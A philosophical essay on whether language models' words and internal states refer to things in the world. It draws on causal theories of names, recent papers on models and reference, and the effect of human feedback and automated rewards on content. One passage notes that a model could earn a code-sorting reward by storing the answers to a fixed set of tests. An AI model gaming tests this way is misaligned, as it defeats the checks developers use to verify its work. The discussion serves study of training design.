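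Kripke replied that later speakers' intention to talk about the island of Madagascar overrides their intention to preserve the name's old reference. Evans proposed instead that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it, which for "Madagascar" is now the island. Michael Devitt allowed that many separate encounters with the bearer, not only the first naming, can tie a name to it. These changes make the theory easier to apply to language models, because a training text hardly ever records a naming but often records later encounters.

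The *qua problem* concerns the naming itself (*qua* is Latin for "as"). Suppose someone points to an animal and says that "tiger" will apply to everything of the same kind. The animal is a tiger, but it is also a cat, a mammal, a predator and a striped thing. The namer's causal contact with it is the same whichever of these kinds she means. Devitt and Kim Sterelny thought that she must also have some description in mind, such as "the species". This brings descriptions back into the theory, though only for the namer.

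A borrower doesn't have to solve the problem again, because earlier speakers have already narrowed the word down to one kind. Text may therefore be a better source than sensors. The Oslo network's history could not always separate winter from cold weather, but people who use the word "winter" do. A model that could borrow the reference of "winter" would get the season but not which months it covers, because the word refers to the months around January in Oslo and around July in Sydney. The rest of the text must show which place the writer means.

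### Luke's message and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply the causal theory to text-only models. They start with ants at a picnic that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, while Luke, a friend taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. The ants have said nothing, although someone who sees their tracks can read a meaning into them.

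Luke's whole knowledge of Peano comes from one short article, which mistakenly said something about Peano that is true of Gödel. This is the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano, and he can't tell Peano from Gödel, but he still refers to Peano when he uses the name.

1. A speaker can refer to something with a name without having met it, being able to recognise it, or having true beliefs about it beyond trivial ones.
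2. What makes the name refer is that the speaker belongs to a linguistic community whose uses of the name trace back to its bearer.
3. The texts on which developers train a language model contain names with histories of this kind.
4. A model trained on these texts belongs to the community in the relevant sense.
5. So when the model produces "Peano", the word refers to Peano.

Luke's case supports the first premise. It also undermines an attempt to rescue the older view by saying that Luke at least knows people called this man "Peano". Following Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that Peano's contemporaries knew him by a different name and that "Peano" came later. Luke's belief about what they called him would then be false too, but his word would still refer to Peano. The Twin Earth and elm examples support the second premise. The third is hard to deny, and it gives a reply to the complaint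 that a model receives only form. The strings a model receives have histories that give them a reference, whether or not the model has access to those histories.

The argument then depends on the fourth premise, which Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved. Their evidence is that models use language and take part in conversations in fairly ordinary ways. They consider two objections. The first is that a member of the community must draw some of the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". They find it hard to see why this would exclude models, whose training teaches them connections between words. The second is that a member needs the right intentions. Luke intends to refer to whoever proved the theorem but doesn't, so reference can't depend on intentions based on his beliefs about the bearer. It also can't require explicit thoughts about one's linguistic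 community, because small children refer without having any. The weaker requirement left is an implicit intention to use words as the community does. Luke has this intention and ants have nothing like it, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have it.

Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with a screen of text as his only contact with the world. He gradually learns to use it competently. Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano, even though he is as isolated as a text-only model. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks isolation prevents reference, but it helps less with the fourth premise, because Izzy is a person and we assume he has the intention that Kripke requires.

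### Design in place of intention

Koch (2025), in *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, argues that a model doesn't need the intention. He assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states, so that his case will hold even on the least favourable view of them. He considers only *semantic reference*, what a word itself stands for, and sets aside *speaker's reference*, what a speaker has in mind when using the word.

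Koch then asks when a human borrower needs an intention. Someone who already knows a name usually produces it automatically, without a new intention to use it as others do. Once the name is part of her vocabulary, it is enough that she doesn't intend to use it differently. A model meets this condition trivially, since by assumption it intends nothing. When a speaker first picks up a name, something must ensure that her future uses will continue the earlier ones, and in people this is an intention. But Kripke introduced the intention only to exclude cases like the aardvark, and Koch thinks another mechanism that excludes them would serve equally well. Developers build language models to apply words as the training texts do, and he takes this design to be the mechanism.

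Koch extends the argument to the rival causal theories. Evans's theory relies on the information a speaker associates with a name, which he understood as something like beliefs. For a model, Koch replaces these with stored data about which words tend to surround the name. The name would then refer to the dominant source of the information that the human writers associated with it, so its reference would still depend on those writers.

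Mitchell Green, in a reply to this paper, rejected the claim that models use words in "just the same way" as the training texts. He pointed out that a model represents words by vectors based on their statistical distribution, which people don't appear to do. Models also can't do everything that the writers did with the words. A writer may have described a beach ball in front of her as red, apologised, or given a warning, and a model that can't perceive anything or apologise isn't using the words in the same way.

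Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers that he was describing what developers build models to do, not how the models do it. As for the beach ball, the causal theory was supposed to explain how people can refer to things they have never perceived. And a person who couldn't apologise or warn anybody could still use proper names.

These answers meet the objections as Green stated them, but a difficulty remains with the aardvark. Koch says that the design rules out such cases, but a model will write a story about an aardvark named Napoleon if a user asks for one. The name in the story doesn't refer to the emperor, and the same training lets the model continue either use of the name. So the design preserves whichever use the surrounding text has established. This is usually the common use, but the design alone doesn't fix the reference.

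Green's own, simpler proposal used J. L. Austin's notion of a *phatic act*, the act of producing words as parts of a language, with its vocabulary and grammar. Someone who repeats the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding it can still perform a phatic act, and her word "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Dust that happens to settle in the shape of the sentence contains no words. Since language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concluded that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual reference.

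Koch replies that Austin required speakers to produce words *as* belonging to a language, which takes an intention. A competent speaker whose cough sounds like "go" has not performed a phatic act. He also suspects that grammar is the wrong kind of thing to connect a name to its bearer. Suppose he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka", and somebody happens to have it. His utterance is grammatical, but he hasn't referred to that person. This seems a decisive objection to the claim that grammatical competence is enough for reference, because nothing in grammar connects the name to one person rather than another.

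### What the developers meant

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler builds his account on the developers' purposes and denies that a model joins any chain of communication. In his view, a model processes internet posts as data about which words follow which, not as sentences, and what their writers meant doesn't matter. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where what Kant was saying is irrelevant.

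Wheeler nevertheless thinks that a model's sentences are true or false, because its developers designed it to produce true and relevant answers. A thermostat has no intentions, but when it works as intended and displays "70.3 F", what it displays is true. Wheeler also gives the example of an email account he shares with his son, who is also named Samuel, where automatic messages from a bank begin "Message for SAMUEL". No one at the bank has either of them in mind, yet each message refers to only one of them because of the purposes that the bank and its customers share.

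Wheeler supports his account of training partly by quoting ChatGPT's answers about itself. He grants that it would be "crazy" to credit ChatGPT with introspection, and treats the answers as summaries of public documentation. His description of next-token training is accurate, but it doesn't refute Koch, because Kripke never required a borrower to process a name in any particular way. The intentions of the people who wrote the training text can affect which words they wrote, even if the training algorithm uses only the words.

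Koch's and Wheeler's views give different results when the only text about Peano in a model's training data is the mistaken sentence that Luke read. On Koch's view, the model's "Peano" refers to Peano. Wheeler thinks a model treats names more or less as descriptions, so on his view the name should refer to Gödel, unless the developers' purposes somehow correct this. Kripke's original objection to treating names as descriptions therefore applies to Wheeler's account.

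*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) raises another objection to relying on developers' purposes. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced words that refer. And if purposes did matter in this way, the purpose of next-token training would be to predict text, which would support the sceptic.

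### Whether borrowing needs a deferential intention

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) accept the causal theory but think its supporters have dropped an essential part, Kripke's requirement that a borrower intend to defer. Without this intention, they argue, a word that a speaker acquires from a community that uses it either gets a new reference or has none.

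Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument concerns ambiguity. Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but it is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Her listeners take her to mean the cricket bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to pronouns, to words such as "tall" that need a comparison, and to words that differ between dialects. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain. They conclude that intentions help determine the meaning of every word on every occasion.

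One of their own cases counts against this. If Sita overhears the sentence, doesn't know which kind of bat the speaker meant, and passes it on, the original speaker's intention determines what she reports. They consider such cases rare, but a model's output might be one. The comparison is weaker for new sentences, which have no single earlier speaker. They raise the same difficulty about names. Millions of people are named Muhammad, and if the main source of a model's vector for the name were the famous boxer, a message telling some other Muhammad his credit score would refer to the boxer.

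They argue that models can't resolve such ambiguities, because the vector for "bat" is the same whichever bat the text is about. This is true of the initial vector, but in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, later layers combine each word's vector with those of the words around it. The internal state for "bat" is therefore different after "the batsman dropped his" than after "out of the cave flew a". Where the context determines the meaning, the states can reflect it. Where it doesn't, as when a model produces Sita's sentence with no context, there may be no fact about which bat is meant.

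The intentions they require are modest and take no conscious thought. When Lucy reads about Peano on a web page and later uses his name, her deference consists in having acquired a concept from that page, which combines with her other concepts and explains how she uses the name. If she later gave the name to an aardvark, she would need a new concept. They argue that models can't have such implicit attitudes because the same network design can process images, protein sequences or brain scans, and a model has no way of knowing that its vectors stand for words. But the causal theory doesn't generally require a borrower to know what makes her word refer. Their more important claim is that nothing in the model plays the role of Lucy's concept, which is a claim about the model's internal states. If training on sentences about Peano produces a state that explains the model's later uses of the name,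 it is unclear what Lucy has that the model lacks.

Gary Ostertag has also argued that models don't intend to refer in line with a linguistic community, and Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that there is plenty of room for this view. One might add that such intentions require consciousness or goals of one's own. But Mandelkern and Linzen warn against requiring more of a model than of a child.

In a 2024 rejoinder to Mandelkern and Linzen, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names, but object to generalising from it. Koch tries to widen the class. Kripke thought that words like "gold" get their reference from samples and are passed along chains as names are. Koch extends this to *paradigm terms*, whose application depends on being of the same type as certain samples, and he includes "money" and "point guard" among them. This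 covers many nouns but not "and", "was born" or "quite tall". Texts often use such expressions to describe how things are related, so a theory of names leaves much of what a text conveys unexplained.

### Photocopies and newly coined names

Lederman and Mahowald avoid the question of intentions by distinguishing two ways an inscription can refer. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has *basic* reference, because its author has beliefs and intentions. When a photocopier reproduces the page, the word on the copy has *derivative* reference, because it comes from the original in the right way. Even if a page falls out of a book and a broken photocopier copies it by accident, with nobody supervising, the copies still refer to Shakespeare.

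They apply this to very simple language models. A program that draws single words at random from a collection of texts copies each word, so the words refer. But if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole has no meaning, because nothing in the texts accounts for the combination of words. They argue that a modern language model is different because its sentences depend on a general property of the training text, which they call *intelligibility*. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. On this account, even a sentence that nobody has written before can get its meaning from the training text.

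Hattiangadi and Schoubye question whether models respond to intelligibility. As with the messages about seasons and directions, another community could interpret the same texts very differently without changing the result of training, so the model responds only to patterns that accompany intelligibility. This is probably right, but it doesn't rule out derivative reference. A photocopier also responds only to marks on paper and would copy the other community's pages just as well, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies keep the meaning of what they copy. They think a model changes its texts too much to count as a copier, so the dispute is about how much a process can change texts and still preserve their reference.

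Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts using the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so there was no earlier reference to inherit.

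They look for other human intentions that might supply one. The intentions of the reviewers who rated the model's answers during later training probably can't, since models without this training could plausibly do the task too. A user's intentions wouldn't be enough either, because someone could enter random prompts that happened to include this one. They find the reader's intentions more promising, but people can also read a sentence that the wind has drawn in the sand, so a reader's intentions don't distinguish the model's sentence from the wind's.

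The remaining possibility is that the model itself has intentions. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Saying that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre explains how it would answer further questions about her. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that such cases give some evidence that language models have intentions, at least for anyone who takes interpretationism seriously.

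Kripke allowed a description to introduce a name, so "Marion Starlight" might refer to whoever fits the facts stated. But several of these facts also fit Saint-Just, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. The user didn't know who the person was, since the game was to guess. So if the name refers to Robespierre and not to Saint-Just, something in the model must make the difference, such as an internal state connected with Robespierre that shaped the answer. The word's reference then depends on what the state is about. With borrowed names, if there is any dependence, what the state is about is supposed to depend on the word's reference.

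### From the word to the state

Even if the word "spring" in a model's output refers to spring, the internal state linked to the word may not. The arguments about Peano concern words, and a device can produce words that refer even if none of its parts do. For example, the motor that moves paper through a photocopier helps to produce every "Shakespeare" on the page, but the motor isn't about Shakespeare.

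So a state can cause a word without sharing the word's reference. A model can produce the token "spring" in "Spring follows winter", "The mattress has a broken spring" and "'Spring' has six letters". A state near the output that makes this token probable in all three sentences is at best about the token. A state that occurs only when the text concerns the season, whether the word is "spring" or the Norwegian "vår", is a better candidate for referring to the season.

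Such a state would resemble Lucy's concept of Peano, because training formed it from sentences about spring and it explains how the model uses several words afterwards. If it is a representation at all, the theory of names adds to the earlier comparison between a season and a list of wordings. Each wording on the list already refers to the season because of how people use it. The state behind all of them would then naturally refer to the season too, provided that a state inherits the reference shared by the words it governs. Kripke's theory doesn't supply that principle, because each link in his chain is another use of the name, and an internal state isn't a use of a word.

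*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* raises a related objection to Koch's account and to Mandelkern and Linzen's. A chain of uses may explain why "Paris" remains connected to Paris, but not how a model brings together the many things people associate with the city, or how it treats the word differently when the text is about Paris, Texas. The paper proposes thinking of reference as a *profile*, a structured pattern of descriptions, inferences and corrections, which training turns into numerical relations spread across the network. This describes the inside of a model better than a chain does. But a profile is still a structure, and a different referent could fit it equally well unless the chain also plays a part.

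Splitting words into tokens makes the link between words and a model's internal states less direct. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of "Jackson", which a model might process as "Ja", "ck" and "son". No one has ever used "ck" to refer to anything, so the state for that token has no reference to borrow. They take this as evidence that models lose track of which units have meaning. But the individual sounds in a spoken name don't refer to anything either, and listeners still understand the name. By the time a model reaches "son", its state can depend on all three tokens, so that state could correspond to the whole name. We can't tell from the history of the name "Jackson" which of the model's states does so, because that depends on how the model works.

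Other states have no matching word. The model represents the months as points on a circle, and a passage about the last cold week before the trees blossom might produce a state between the points for March and April. If no word names that part of the year, the state cannot borrow a target from a chain of past uses. The structure of the circle could still supply a target, with the twelve named months as anchors, as structure did for the unlabelled points on a map.

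A causal theory can also apply to states without words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a principle from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, on which a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. This could apply to the unnamed state. But the information behind that state may come from late-March weather, the length of the days and Easter holidays, and no speaker has ever settled which of these is meant. People who borrow a word can leave this question, the qua problem, to earlier speakers, but it returns for states without words.

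Relations present the same difficulty even when every state has a word. Suppose the states *s*₁ to *s*₄ get their referents from the four season words. The step from *s*₁ to *s*₂ could still stand for "is followed by in the year" or for "often appears in the same texts as". English has words for both relations, but the step needn't have come from either. For example, Karkada and colleagues' derivation of the circle of months doesn't use the word "after". Nobody introduced the step by pointing to the passing of the seasons or passed it on to others.

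## Which parts of a network's history could count

The step from one internal state to the next doesn't correspond to a word, so it can't get its subject from a word's meaning. If the step is about the passing of the seasons, something in the network's own training must make it so. That training includes what people wrote about, the words they used, the feedback that adjusted the connections, and sometimes text that another model wrote. We can find out which of these a theory relies on by keeping the finished network the same and imagining a different training history for it.

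### Two communities with the same archive

Suppose the two communities that use the same messages are farmers, who record the seasons, and sailors, who record their ship's heading. "Arn" means *winter* to the farmers and *north* to the sailors, and three other words likewise mean spring or east, summer or south, and autumn or west. The ship keeps turning clockwise, and by coincidence the two sets of records match letter for letter.

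Two laboratories each train a text-only model, one on the farmers' archive and the other on the sailors'. A model's final connections depend on the text, the starting connections, the order of the passages and the arithmetic of the training algorithm. If all of these are the same in both laboratories, the two models end up as identical files.

Under theories that trace content back to the things people wrote about, the state that goes with "arn" is about winter in the farmers' model and about north in the sailors' model, much as "water" refers to different liquids on Earth and Twin Earth.

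*Internalist* theories hold that what a state represents depends only on what is inside the system, so they have to give both models the same content. An internalist could say that both represent an abstract cycle, or that it is indeterminate whether either represents seasons or directions. Someone who thinks that a text-only model's states are about words also gives both models the same content. On that view history matters, but only as far back as the text, and the two models' texts are the same.

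A third laboratory might train a model on both archives at once. If a name refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it, as Evans proposed, the community that wrote more would determine what the model's state is about. The state would be about winter if the farmers wrote 51 per cent of the pages, but about north if they wrote 49 per cent. It seems better for a historical theorist to accept that this state has no single target.

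Real archives are much harder to match, because people who write about winter also write about snow. The sailors would need a word spelled like the farmers' word for snow, for something they mention with north as often as the farmers mention snow with winter. Four words form only six pairs, but 50,000 words form about 1.25 billion. The sailors would have to use each pair together as often as the farmers do, and put the words in the same order.

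This is extremely improbable but possible, and it is much more likely when the two subjects are alike. A village in Norway and a village in Tasmania could each produce the same children's book about the seasons, with snow on the hills in winter and apples in autumn, as long as neither mentions a month. The Norwegian book would be about a winter around January and the Tasmanian one about a winter around July. So the more people write about a subject, the more closely another subject must resemble it to fit the same text.

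Newman's teapot, bridge, planet and sneeze are also ruled out, because no community writes about them as if they formed a cycle. An internalist can't use this argument, since it appeals to causal history.

### A network made by chance

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains, this "Swampman" is a problem for theories that base content on evolution or learning. He would behave like an ordinary person, but his internal states would lack the history those theories require.

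A network's connections are stored as numbers in a file, and a random number generator could in principle produce the same file. For a model with 100 billion connections, each stored as 16 binary digits, the chance of producing an identical file in one attempt is 1 in 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion, so nobody will ever see this happen. But a model running from that file would answer every question exactly as the trained model does, even though no text had shaped it.

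Historical theories imply that the file's states represent nothing, at least at first. Many people find the same conclusion hard to accept about Swampman, who seems to be thinking. It is easier to accept about the file, whose sentences would resemble the one the ants happened to trace in the sand.

The Swampman case also tests whether a system without a history can represent anything, which is Facchin's status question. It is less useful for deciding between rival targets. Suppose chance produces a copy of the Oslo network, with its cycle of four states but no thermometer, ship or training. An internalist who thinks these states represent something still has to say whether they represent the seasons or the compass points, and nothing inside the copy favours either. So the example doesn't help the internalist with isomorphic targets, even if it makes historical theories look too strict.

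Shea accepts that Swampman's states would not have settled contents immediately. But they could acquire contents once Swampman had interacted with his surroundings, learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure. This could happen quickly for a person, but it is harder for a language model in use, because its connections usually stay fixed while people talk to it. To acquire contents, the random file would need further training, or some other process that kept it because of what it does.

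### A model trained on a model's text

Some models learn from text that other models wrote. Suppose the farmers' model produces a new archive, and a laboratory trains a second model on that archive alone. The history of the second model's inputs still leads back to the seasons, but now it passes through the farmers' model.

Theories based on the amount of information treat this link differently from theories based on borrowing, because information can fade along a chain. If every link errs as often as the letter writers did, the information about the season falls from 1.37 bits after one link to 0.11 after ten. Borrowed reference doesn't fade like this, however long the chain is.

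That holds only if each link passes on a reference, and it is disputed whether a model can join a chain of speakers. If the first model's outputs refer only as photocopies do, the second model might still inherit their reference, since a copy of a copy of a page about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare. A name that the first model invented, such as "Marion Starlight", is harder to explain. The second model could learn to use it from the new archive, but the name's history would lead back to a model and not to a person who introduced it.

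In a stranger case, the random file produces the archive. Because the file is identical to the farmers' model, it could write exactly the same text, and a laboratory that trained a model on this text would get the same result. One trained model's history would lead back to the seasons, and the other's would end at a random number generator, but nobody could tell the two apart by inspecting them or their training text. This is odd, but other properties depend on history in the same way, as when a perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a genuine one only in where it came from.

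The first model may also have learned from corrections. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls an output *answerable* to a target to the extent that discrepancies between the two can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. For example, if a kitchen scale drifts, repeated weighing and standard weights can expose the error. People who write about the world correct one another, and a model trained on their text can inherit some of the results. Reynolds calls this *derivative* answerability and says it depends on whether the effects of the corrections survive training. By the same reasoning, a second model could inherit the results of corrections that only the first model received.

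### Whether a hidden difference explains anything

The farmers' model and the sailors' model give the same answer to every prompt, so it is fair to ask what anyone gains by saying that they represent different things. The objection goes like this:

1. We attribute content to a system in order to explain what it does.
2. The farmers' model and the sailors' model do the same things in the same circumstances.
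3. So a difference in content between them would explain nothing that either model does.
4. We have no reason to believe in a difference that explains nothing.

The usual reply is that content can explain how the system came to be built as it is, which is what Dretske's structuring causes explain. Suppose one locksmith cuts a key for a flat, another cuts one for a boat shed, and the two keys have the same teeth. The teeth alone explain how each key turns, but each key has those teeth because of the lock it was cut for. In the same way, the farmers' model has its cycle because spring follows winter, and the sailors' model has its cycle because the ship turned from north to east.

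The objector can answer that the archive is enough to explain the cycle, since the model would be the same if we replaced the farmers with sailors but kept the archive. That is true of the model, but an earlier cause is still part of an explanation when a later one carries its effect. The lock affects the key only through the locksmith's measurements, and the key still has its shape because of the lock. But the archive is part of the explanation too, so this reply doesn't show that the state is about winter rather than the word "arn".

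We can also question the second premise. The models do the same things if we count only the strings they produce, but the farmers use the answers to decide when to sow, and the sailors use them to steer. If the climate changed so that winter no longer came between autumn and spring, the farmers' model would give bad advice, while the sailors' model would be as good as before. We can't tell from the shared file which event would make which model worse.

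This reply is better, but it supports a particular kind of historical theory. If the sailors used the farmers' model by mistake, it would work as well for them as their own. So whether a model is defective depends on who uses it as well as on who wrote its training text. Shea's theory can allow for this because it includes the history of a system's successes.

In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a theory of content for neural networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify the internal states that have content, and help predict what happens when researchers change those states. The source of the training text doesn't help with prediction, because the two models react in the same way to any change, but it does help explain error. If the farmers' model writes "arn" about a day in July in Norway, it has made a mistake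 about the season, whatever the ship was doing. The objection is therefore right that differences in history don't explain how a network works, but it doesn't follow that they explain nothing.

### Correction by the text and correction by the facts

So far the histories have differed in where the training text came from. A network's history also includes what happened when it got things right or wrong, and it can have this kind of history without any training text. Suppose a developer generates files of random weights and keeps the first one that correctly answers a thousand factual questions, including what the capital of Poland is. The network's weights arose by chance, as variations do in natural selection. But the facts help explain why the network still exists, because if the capital of Poland had been Kraków, the developer would have deleted this file and kept a different one.

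Most language models are in nearly the opposite position after next-token training. That training exposed them to a huge amount of text about the world but corrected only their predictions of the next token.

Williams argues that a language model's training determines what counts as success for it. He uses Shea's idea that a system succeeds when it produces the kind of outcome that reinforced its behaviour in the past. A frog snaps at little black flying things, and the habit survived because those things were usually flies, so the frog fails when it catches something else. Next-token training reinforces probable continuations, so a model with no other training succeeds when it writes one, even if it is false.

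In the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must stand in an appropriate causal and informational relation to the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think human-written text meets the first condition. For the second, they distinguish a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next token, from *ultimate* functions it fulfils by doing so, such as describing the world accurately.

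They find such an ultimate function in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which usually follows next-token training. The 2023 version of the paper by Coelho Mollo and Millière describes the procedure:

1. Developers choose prompts, including factual questions with one true answer, and the model answers each of them several times.
2. Human raters rank the answers by standards such as truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness.
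3. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these rankings.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

If raters mark down an answer because it is false, its falsehood helps cause the resulting adjustment to the network. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that internal states that help the model give true answers then survive this training because they carry information about how things are. Williams agrees that such feedback can give a model tasks that involve the facts and not only the text.

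In Williams's example of Poland's capital, suppose developers train two models before the capital moves from Warsaw to Kraków, one only to predict the next token and the other also with feedback for truthfulness. After the move, both go on writing "Warsaw", as most people do. By Williams's standard, the first model has succeeded, because "Warsaw" is still the most probable word. The second has made a mistake about Poland, because its task was to give the true answer.

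The feedback could have had this effect without changing the second model much. If the model's answers about capitals were already true, raters would have approved of them, and the states behind them would have stayed roughly as they were. Natural selection can also preserve a trait that is already useful, and biologists can still say that the trait has a function. But the feedback must have been able to make a difference. If no rater ever saw an answer about Poland or anything similar, it is hard to see how feedback could have selected the states behind the model's answers about Poland because they were accurate. A historical theory therefore has to say how far approval of one answer also counts in favour of the states behind other answers.

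Knowing the whole model's task doesn't settle what its internal states represent either. Williams points out that a model trained only on next tokens could represent the facts as an intermediate step. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capital and then move away from it. The model would succeed by matching the text, but one of its states would be about Poland. Conversely, a model trained for truthfulness might give true answers by relying on patterns in how people use the names of countries and cities.

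Coelho Mollo and Millière also tentatively suggest that next-token training can sometimes be enough on its own. If a model learns from records of a board game, it may have to keep track of the board to predict the next move, so training would select states that track the board. They think this is most plausible in domains with strict rules.

In 2023 they suggested that the examples in a prompt could also be a source of such functions, though a briefer one. A user might list several colour words with the numerical codes for their colours and then ask for the code of another word. Success depends on the actual colour, and they cite research according to which learning from a prompt works like a temporary adjustment of the network's connections. However, the examples are inputs, and nothing corrects the model if its answer is wrong, so this seems to be a weaker case than feedback.

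### What the raters' approval depends on

What matters is that raters' approval can depend on facts about Poland. Although they judge only text and never show the model Poland, a rater can find out about the country before she ranks the answers. If the government moves the capital to Kraków and she reads the announcement, she will start to prefer "Kraków". The move then affects the feedback, although the model receives no new text about it.

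How much this adds depends on how often raters check. Suppose they rank answers to 1,000 questions. For 900 of the questions, the answer that most people write is true. For the other 100 it is a common mistake. The raters know the answers to the 900. They find the truth for 60 of the other 100 and share the common mistake about the remaining 40. If they always prefer the answer they believe, the rewarded answers match three things to different degrees:

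| What the rewarded answer could match | Matches out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The truth | 960 |
| What most people write | 940 |
| What the raters believe | 1,000 |

The rewards fit the truth slightly better than they fit common opinion. If the raters had checked nothing and shared all 100 mistakes, 900 of the rewarded answers would match the truth and all 1,000 would match common opinion, so the feedback would favour the same answers as the text. Human feedback therefore adds a link to the world only where the raters' beliefs have a better source than what people usually write.

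But the raters' beliefs match every time, so they are a proximal rival to the truth, just as words were to the seasons. A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that these beliefs are themselves about Poland, so a model that learns to agree with them learns to meet a standard that concerns Poland. In the same way, a pupil's geography test is still about geography even if the teacher who marks it is sometimes wrong.

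Cojocariu argues that a language model's selection history is connected to the world only through the raters. Theories that base content on selection gained their credibility from animals without language, whose states helped them to feed or escape. In Cojocariu's view, these theories are less convincing for systems that training selects for linguistic adequacy. A frog that misses a fly goes hungry whatever anyone thinks, whereas a model loses its reward only if someone, or a reward model trained on people's rankings, marks its answer down. But children also learn from other people's corrections, as in Dretske's account of the child who learns what a bird is. The difference is that the child also sees the birds, which a text-only model can't do.

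The reward model adds another link, because it scores answers in the last stage of training using preferences it learned earlier from human raters. If Poland moved its capital after the raters had finished, the reward model would probably go on favouring "Warsaw", and further training would reinforce the mistake. The language model's link to the facts therefore runs through what the raters knew when they ranked the answers.

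Raters also reward qualities other than truth. Developers ask them to consider whether an answer is helpful and harmless, and a rater may prefer an answer because it is clear or polite. Reynolds expects human preference feedback to improve how well a model's answers fit the conversation before it improves how well they match the facts. This is only a prediction, but it fits the example of the 1,000 questions. Raters can judge whether an answer suits the conversation from the text in front of them, but they often have to look elsewhere to judge whether it is true.

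Reynolds also cites a 2026 paper in which Ruyant concludes that language models represent what is appropriate to write rather than the world. A selection theory would support Ruyant if raters mostly reward suitable answers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière if raters mostly reward true ones. On such a theory, what a model's states represent could depend on the instructions developers gave raters and on how carefully the raters followed them.

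### Rewards that don't depend on a rater

Some training doesn't involve raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe an agent that moves around a virtual room. When it looks at an unfamiliar object, it receives a sentence such as "This is a dax". Later it is told to pick up a dax and rewarded if it does. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with SayCan, in which a language model breaks requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot acts in the real world, but its successes and failures don't change the language model. There is therefore a stronger case that the virtual agent has states about its objects, even though those objects exist only in a computer.

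A text-only model can get feedback of this kind without a body. DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025) partly with rewards that a program computed by checking the final answers to mathematics problems and running the model's code on test cases. If a model has to write code that sorts a list of numbers, a computer runs the code and checks the result, so the reward depends on what the code does, regardless of what anyone believes about it.

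A proximal rival can arise here too. If the computer always tests with the same ten lists, a program that merely stores the ten correct results will earn the reward, so the rewards fit "passes these ten tests" and "sorts lists" equally well. Developers can remove this rival fairly easily by generating new lists each time. Varying the circumstances of a fact about Poland is much harder, so code may give a model's states a more definite target than factual questions do.

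However, a link to the behaviour of programs doesn't connect the model to everything it writes about. For example, sorting lists correctly doesn't connect any internal state with snow. Checks on mathematics are also limited, because a program that compares a final answer with a stored solution is still comparing strings and relies on the people who supplied the solution.

Tools can also provide corrections after training has finished. Reynolds describes a model that writes a function, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code, and attributes this ability to detect and repair new errors, *corrective control*, to the model together with its tools. A model that can search for news could similarly find out that the capital has moved to Kraków. But Reynolds treats corrective control as separate from what the model's states represent. On a theory where what a state is about depends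 on training, a search during a conversation doesn't change what it is about, because the search leaves the network's connections as they were. Developers could change what the state is about by training the model further and rewarding it when its searches lead to correct answers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in a system of this kind belongs to the language model, a part of it that does the planning, or the whole loop of model and tools. They suggest that different components might get their contents through different histories.

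For training to connect a text-only model with the seasons, the model's rewards would have to depend on them. Suppose the model writes a forecast for Oslo each evening, and a thermometer reading the next day determines its reward. The model never receives the reading as input, so it is still text-only. But the weather now affects its connection weights without anyone first writing about it.

The farmers and the sailors could do the same with their identical models, rewarding the farmers' model for predicting next month's season and the sailors' model for predicting next month's heading. The seasons will keep their order, but the captain can turn the ship the other way. If the captain does, the rewards will differ, the connections will change in different ways, and the two models will begin to give different answers. If the captain happens to keep turning the ship in step with the seasons,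 the rewards will be the same, and the models will still differ only in where their text and feedback came from.

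## Experiments on whether internal structure follows the world or the text

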